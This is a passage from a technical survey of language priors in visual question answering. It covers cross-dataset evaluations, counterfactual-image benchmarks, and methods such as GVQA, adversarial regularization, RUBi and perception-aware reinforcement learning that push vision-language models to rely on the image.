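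### Agrawal's cross-dataset study

In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022), Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on others without further adjustment. They used VQA v2, GQA (which has more compositional questions), Visual Genome, and VizWiz, a collection of photographs and spoken questions from visually impaired people. Nobody had designed the differences between these datasets around a question's first words. The paper cites Teney and colleagues' objection that knowing how a split was made can make progress look greater than it is.

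The two models, ViLBERT and ALBEF, had both learned from millions of captioned images before training on a VQA dataset. Accuracy dropped by at least 5.3 points whenever the test dataset differed from the training dataset, and the largest drops were on VizWiz.

Some errors were familiar. A ViLBERT model trained on VQA v2 often answered "2" to Visual Genome questions when the right answer was "1". Another ViLBERT model, trained on Visual Genome, answered "helmet" when asked what a skateboarder was wearing for protection, even if the skateboarder wasn't wearing one.

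But two datasets differ in many ways besides how common each answer is. In VQA v2, the answer "chair" usually goes with questions about what someone is sitting on, while GQA asks about a "kind of furniture". ViLBERT's accuracy on "chair" fell from 48% on VQA v2 to 38% on GQA, which the researchers attribute to the change in wording. Many models also choose from a fixed list of answers. With the list from VQA v2, a perfect model could reach at most 43.6% accuracy on VizWiz.

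Agrawal and colleagues tried to account for some of these differences. A gap remained when they counted only questions whose answers were on the training list. Human judges accepted many answers that exact matching had rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 33.5 points, usually more on unfamiliar datasets, so the gap narrowed but did not close. The study supports the claim that good scores on one dataset do not transfer well, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from priors. VQA-CP isolates the priors better, but its reversal is artificial.

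The researchers also ran both models on VQA-CP. The best version of ALBEF fell 22.5 points, from 72.1% on VQA v2 to 49.6% on VQA-CP. Counterfactual VQA, a method that directly models language bias, lost only about 10 points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that modeling the bias helps more than a newer architecture or more pretraining data. However, Counterfactual VQA was a leading method on VQA-CP, so its smaller loss may come partly from exploiting the same reversal as Teney's programs.

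### Images that contradict what models expect

Current vision-language models learn from so much web data that researchers can't easily re-divide it into training and test sets, but researchers can create images that contradict common knowledge. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) introduced ViLP, a benchmark in which the correct answer can be found only by looking at an unusual image, such as a zebra with odd markings. The best ViLP result listed in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) is 70.0%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

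Many earlier tests included a misleading statement in the prompt, so a model might have followed the statement instead of its prior. Vo and colleagues therefore asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They added a leg to images of animals and a stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chessboards and other familiar patterns.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the original images correctly. They averaged 17.05% on the altered images and 2.12% on questions about animals' legs. The overall average includes yes/no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives about 50%. Without these, it would be about 11%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 showed similar problems. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

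A wrong count could mean that a model is bad at counting. To check this, Vo and colleagues also measured a "bias rate", the share of answers that match common knowledge, such as "4" for a dog with five legs. The bias rate was 75.70%, and only about 7% of answers were wrong in some other way.

Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and lowered the bias rate to 35.12%, while other errors grew to about 27%. Familiar surroundings had pushed the models towards the expected answer, but the models often miscounted even without them. In a separate test on legs, a simple classifier identified the correct count from the output of the models' vision encoders with 95.26% accuracy, so for those images at least, the information was available and the models failed to use it.

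These results are from 2025 and may not hold for the leading models of late 2026, but counting is still difficult for newer ones. In *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of visual perception, models including GPT-6 Astra and Qwen 3.8 Max counted with 4.6% to 27.5% accuracy. The benchmark was not designed to detect priors, so a low score could come from weak perception or from reliance on priors.

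*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer easy questions consistently. Its 544 text and image prompts come in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. A model that gets one picture right by guessing the usual answer should fail on some variants, much as a question-only model fails on one half of a VQA v2 pair.

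The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on repeated tries, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If each prompt got four tries and errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right in about 61% of families. The errors therefore seem to cluster in particular families. Even in those families the five models don't fail every time, since they could solve every family when given four tries.

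Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. The share is partly due to how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, since they kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had gotten wrong. The exam also has no equivalent of Vo and colleagues' bias rate, so there is no way to tell from its results whether a model misread the picture or gave the usual answer.

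## Models built or trained to rely on the image

In the paper that introduced VQA-CP, Agrawal and her colleagues also proposed GVQA, a model whose architecture restricts how it can use the question. A year later she helped develop adversarial regularization, which changes the training objective instead of the architecture. Both methods build on the Stacked Attention Network (SAN), so their results are fairly easy to compare.

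### How SAN combines the question and the image

Many earlier models summarized the whole picture in one list of numbers. Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, instead divided it into a grid of 196 squares and gave each square its own list, or vector, vᵢ. Their network also turns the question into a vector, q. It compares q with every square and gives each square a weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted sum of the squares, added to q, makes a new query:

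u = q + Σ pᵢvᵢ

The network then weights the squares again, using u in place of q, and a classifier picks an answer from the result. In an example question about what is sitting in a basket on a bicycle, the first pass covers the bicycle, the basket and its contents, and the second narrows to the dogs in the basket.

Each pass adds to the query without removing anything, so the classifier still receives q as part of its input. It can learn to answer "white" to questions that begin "What color is the", regardless of which part of the image the model attends to. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a question determines both what a model should recognize in the image and what kind of answer it should give, and that models that don't separate these two roles tend to learn the usual answer instead of using the image.

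### How GVQA answers two questions

GVQA separates the roles by giving each component only part of the input. It handles "What color is the dog?" in five steps:

1. A question classifier determines that this is not a yes/no question.
2. A simple rule deletes the question type, "What color is the", and passes on "dog".
3. The visual concept classifier uses "dog" to find the right part of the image, with two passes of attention as in SAN. It checks for about 2,000 concepts and outputs "black", "dog" and "furry". It never receives the deleted words, so it can't associate them with "white".
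4. The answer cluster predictor receives the whole question but no image. It chooses one of 50 groups of similar answers, in this case colors.
5. The answer predictor receives the outputs of steps 3 and 4, but neither the question nor the image. "Black" is the only recognized concept that is a color, so it answers "black".

For "Is the person wearing shorts?", the visual concept classifier again lists what it recognizes in the relevant part of the image. A concept extractor uses the grammatical roles of the words to pick out only "shorts" from the question. The visual verifier then compares "shorts" with the recognized concepts and answers "yes" or "no". It doesn't receive the opening words "Is the person", which usually went with the answer "no" in training.

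The separation is incomplete. The answer predictor learns from the training answers, so it could still favor "white" whenever the chosen group is colors.

The team had no labels for the concepts in each image, so they took them from the questions and answers. If the answer to a question about a bus was "red", they counted red as present and all other colors as absent. This assumes that the relevant part of the image has one main object with one main color, which isn't true of a black-and-white dog.

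### What GVQA gained and lost

The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1 | SAN | 26.88 | 35.34 | 11.34 | 24.70 |
| VQA-CP v1 | GVQA | 39.23 | 64.72 | 11.87 | 24.86 |
| VQA-CP v2 | SAN | 24.96 | 38.35 | 11.14 | 21.74 |
| VQA-CP v2 | GVQA | 31.30 | 57.99 | 13.68 | 22.14 |
| VQA v1 | SAN | 55.86 | 78.54 | 33.46 | 44.51 |
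| VQA v1 | GVQA | 51.12 | 76.90 | 32.79 | 36.43 |
| VQA v2 | SAN | 52.02 | 68.89 | 34.55 | 43.80 |
| VQA v2 | GVQA | 48.24 | 72.03 | 31.17 | 34.65 |

To check that the gain did not depend on one favorable split of the data, the team created four versions of VQA-CP v2 with different random seeds. GVQA beat SAN on all four, by 4.80 to 11.09 points, with an average gain of 7.14.

On VQA-CP v1, almost all of GVQA's gain comes from yes/no questions. Its accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 0.16 points and remained 15 points below MCB's, although GVQA beat MCB overall.

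The team also replaced GVQA's components one at a time with more conventional ones. When they replaced the concept extractor with an LSTM that reads the whole question, overall accuracy on VQA-CP v1 fell to 27.28% and yes/no accuracy to 35.96%, almost exactly SAN's scores. GVQA's advantage therefore depends on the visual verifier not receiving the question's opening words.

A program by Teney and colleagues that ignored the image scored far above GVQA on yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2, so GVQA's gain on those questions is weak evidence that it used the image. GVQA's 3.14-point lead over SAN on yes/no questions in VQA v2 is better evidence, because the usual answers in that dataset are the same in training and test, so a model gains nothing by avoiding them.

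GVQA's overall accuracy was 4.74 points below SAN's on VQA v1 and 3.78 points below on VQA v2, mainly because it scored eight or nine points lower on "other" questions. One likely reason is that it often misidentifies the kind of answer needed. On VQA-CP v1, its answer cluster predictor chose the listed group for only 54.06% of questions. A clustering program made the groups, so some of these errors may be harmless.

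GVQA's intermediate outputs make such errors easy to find. When asked for the most prominent ingredient in a dish, the model answered "carrots" instead of "pasta". The visual concept classifier had recognized both, but the answer cluster predictor had chosen the vegetable cluster.

This transparency lowers accuracy on VQA-CP v1. When the team removed the part of the training loss that makes the visual concept classifier identify named concepts, accuracy rose to 40.95%, but the classifier's outputs no longer had readable meanings. On VQA v1, however, the same change lowered accuracy from 51.12% to 48.51%.

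### Training against a question-only opponent

Researchers must train GVQA's many parts in stages and redesign them for each new base model. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) proposed a method that works with most existing models. These models use a question encoder g to turn the question into a vector q, an image encoder h to turn the image into a vector v, and a function f to predict an answer from q and v.

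The method adds a small question-only network, f_Q, as an opponent. It shares the question encoder with the main model, so it receives q but no image. During training:

- The opponent learns to predict the answer from q as well as it can.
- The training program calculates the gradient, meaning how the question encoder would have to change to help or hurt the opponent, and reverses its sign. The encoder then changes in the direction that makes the opponent worse.
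- The main model also learns to answer correctly in the usual way, which stops the encoder from discarding everything.

If q contains enough information to suggest "white" as the color of a plate, the opponent can use that information to answer, and the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to remove it. The main model then has to get the color from the image.

Too much of this pressure is harmful, because the encoder may even lose the information that "What color" calls for a color. Some expectations are also reasonable before looking, as long as the image can change them. The paper therefore adds a term that rewards the main model for being more certain than the opponent:

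L_H = average of [H(f_Q(q)) − H(f(v, q))]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the opponent gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, its entropy is 1 bit. If the main model gives "yes" a probability of 95%, its entropy is 0.29 bits, so the difference is 0.71 bits. This difference resembles the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), but according to the paper it isn't a proper estimate, because the opponent's prediction need not equal the average of the main model's predictions over possible images. The difference also measures confidence, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

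The full objective is:

min over f, g, h and max over f_Q of [L_VQA − λ_Q L_QA − λ_H L_H]

L_VQA is the main model's average loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. L_QA is the same loss for the opponent. The nonnegative weights λ_Q and λ_H set the strength of L_QA and L_H. Because L_QA is subtracted, the opponent makes the expression larger by answering well, and the question encoder makes it smaller by preventing that. In practice, L_H changes only the question encoder, because otherwise the main model could optimize it by becoming overconfident.

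The researchers tested the method on SAN and on UpDn (Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention), a stronger model that weights detected objects instead of grid squares. The table shows overall accuracy in percent. SAN's score on VQA v2 differs slightly from its score in the GVQA paper.

| Model | VQA-CP v1 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v1 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 26.88 | 24.96 | 55.86 | 52.41 |
| SAN + opponent | 28.02 | 27.24 | 52.01 | 52.18 |
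| SAN + entropy term | 27.83 | 25.75 | 54.08 | 52.38 |
| SAN + both | 43.43 | 33.29 | 52.15 | 52.31 |
| UpDn | – | 39.74 | – | 63.48 |
| UpDn + opponent | – | 40.08 | – | 60.53 |
| UpDn + entropy term | – | 40.43 | – | 63.43 |
| UpDn + both | – | 41.17 | – | 62.75 |

With both terms, SAN beat GVQA on all four datasets. The terms lowered SAN's accuracy on VQA v2 by only 0.1 points on the validation set, but by 2.33 points on the official test set.

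The gains again came mostly from yes/no questions. On VQA-CP v1, SAN's yes/no accuracy rose from 35.34% to 74.16%, while its accuracy on "other" questions rose from 24.70% to 25.32%. On VQA-CP v2, UpDn's yes/no accuracy rose from 42.27% to 65.49%, but its accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.05% to 35.48%. SAN's accuracy on "other" questions in VQA-CP v2 rose by 4.28 points.

A separate check confirmed that the encoder had changed as intended. A question-only network scored 24.84% on the VQA-CP v2 training set using ordinary SAN's encoding, while the opponent scored 13.85% using the regularized encoding. The answer was harder to predict from the regularized encoding, but this doesn't establish that the main model used the right part of the image instead.

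### Side effects of the opponent

*Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) added the opponent, without the entropy term, to another implementation of UpDn. This raised overall accuracy on VQA-CP v1 from 37.87% to 45.69%. Accuracy rose by 35.06 points on yes/no questions but fell by 15.74 points on "other" questions.

On "Is there a" questions, accuracy rose from 16.75% to 93.41%. The correct answer to these questions in this test set is "yes", so a program that always output "yes" would do just as well. Grand and Belinkov, however, take the high yes/no scores as a sign that the model had to some degree learned to answer without priors.

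Accuracy fell sharply where the usual answers still applied, from 65.79% to 46.94% on held-out training questions from VQA-CP v1 and from 62.68% to 46.34% on the original VQA v1. The drop on VQA v1 was much bigger than Ramakrishnan and colleagues had found. The missing entropy term may be part of the reason, but Grand and Belinkov could not fully explain the difference.

The reversed gradients also made training unstable. On VQA-CP v2, the opponent at first lowered accuracy from 38.80% to 36.33%. The model reached 42.33% only when the researchers trained it normally for 2,000 steps and gradually increased the opponent's influence over the next 4,000.

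Some of the regularized model's mistakes suggest that the question encoder had lost too much information. The model answered "beach" when asked which animal was in a picture, and it failed on a question about mustard, where knowing that mustard is usually yellow would have helped.

### Whether the gains come from looking

Other researchers used people's judgments of which image regions matter. Two of their methods, HINT and SCR, train a model so that those regions have more influence on its answers. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the judgments were responsible for the methods' gains.

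On VQA-CP v2, training UpDn to emphasize the image regions that people judged relevant raised its accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% with HINT and to 49.1% with SCR. Emphasizing irrelevant regions instead gave 48.0% with HINT and 49.2% with SCR, and emphasizing random regions gave 48.1% and 49.1%. Even with the human judgments, the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant only 29.76% of the time for HINT and 19.78% for SCR.

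Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training helped by disrupting what the model had learned about common answers. To test this, they added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, whether right or wrong, and contains no information about where to look in the image. When they applied it to just 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9%.

The study did not test GVQA or adversarial regularization, and GVQA's result on VQA v2 yes/no questions is hard to explain in this way. But the study's findings mean that a gain on VQA-CP, even one of eight or nine points, isn't enough to establish visual grounding.

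Reich and Schultz (2024) partly defend methods like HINT in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. The models these methods train receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image, and the detector often misses or misidentifies the relevant object. In experiments on GQA, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them, so the methods often directed models to the wrong objects.

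The researchers inserted the missing objects into the training data and tested on questions with complete information. With these changes, VisFIS, a later method of this type, raised accuracy under changed priors from 62.54% to 68.84%. Under the usual conditions, it raised accuracy only from 43.18% to 44.06%. Repairing the training data relied on human annotations of the objects, which most datasets lack.

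### Reweighting the training examples

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) was the most direct successor to adversarial regularization. It also trains a question-only network alongside the main model, but uses that network's predictions to change how much the main model learns from each example.

If a picture shows a yellow banana, the question-only network can guess the color. Its guess raises the combined score for "yellow", which cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 in the paper's example. The main model therefore learns little from the picture. If the banana is green, the wrong guess raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, and the main model learns more. The researchers discard the question-only network after training.

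On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised its base model's accuracy from 38.46% to 47.11%. Accuracy on "other" questions barely changed (43.20% to 43.18%), so RUBi avoided the large loss that adversarial regularization had caused for UpDn. Most of the gain still came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65%.

### Training current models to use the image

Developers now often improve vision-language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model generates several responses to a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. The reward depends on the answer and usually its format, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer based on careful use of the image.

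Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add a term similar to the 2018 entropy term. They calculate how probable a response is with the full image and with part of it covered (for example, 60%), and reward the model for a large difference. A model can widen this gap without answering better, and training sometimes collapsed as a result, so they also penalize uncertainty with both the full and the covered image.

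With this method, the average score of a model with seven billion parameters rose from 58.78% to 61.66% across the benchmarks, and its counting score rose from 73.94% to 89.81%. Relative gains across the models ranged from 4.4% to 17.5%, but the largest was measured against a baseline whose training had collapsed. In a manual check, errors in reading the image fell by 30.5%.

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* that models depended less on direct access to the image when the text already contained the visual details they needed. Low dependence on the image late in a response may only mean that the model has already written those details down.

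Training can raise a model's accuracy on questions with real images for reasons other than better use of the images. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on geometry questions and tested it with the diagrams. Training with the diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 points, while training with blank gray images raised it by 12.5. For a seven-billion-parameter model, training with gray images produced 78% of the gain from training with the diagrams. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found gains from training without visible images on physics problems.

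These results make other improvements harder to interpret. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, rewarding a small model for correct, properly formatted answers raised its accuracy from 40.9% to as much as 58.4% on questions from unfamiliar sources. The researchers conclude that training can partly remove reliance on textual priors, but some of the gain could have come from better reasoning or formatting.

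Ye and colleagues changed the training questions so that guessing would rarely earn the reward. Their diagrams contain labeled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Each diagram is paired with a nearly identical one, and in many pairs the same question has a different answer for each diagram, much as in VQA v2. In one pair, the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6.

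Over 100 training steps, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on new diagrams with more points than any in training. It had already reached 74.0% after 30 steps, when a model trained on gray images had barely improved. The model also improved on independently designed tasks that involve locating a point and reading its coordinates. When the researchers added captions that gave away the answers to the training questions, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, although the images and the reward were the same.
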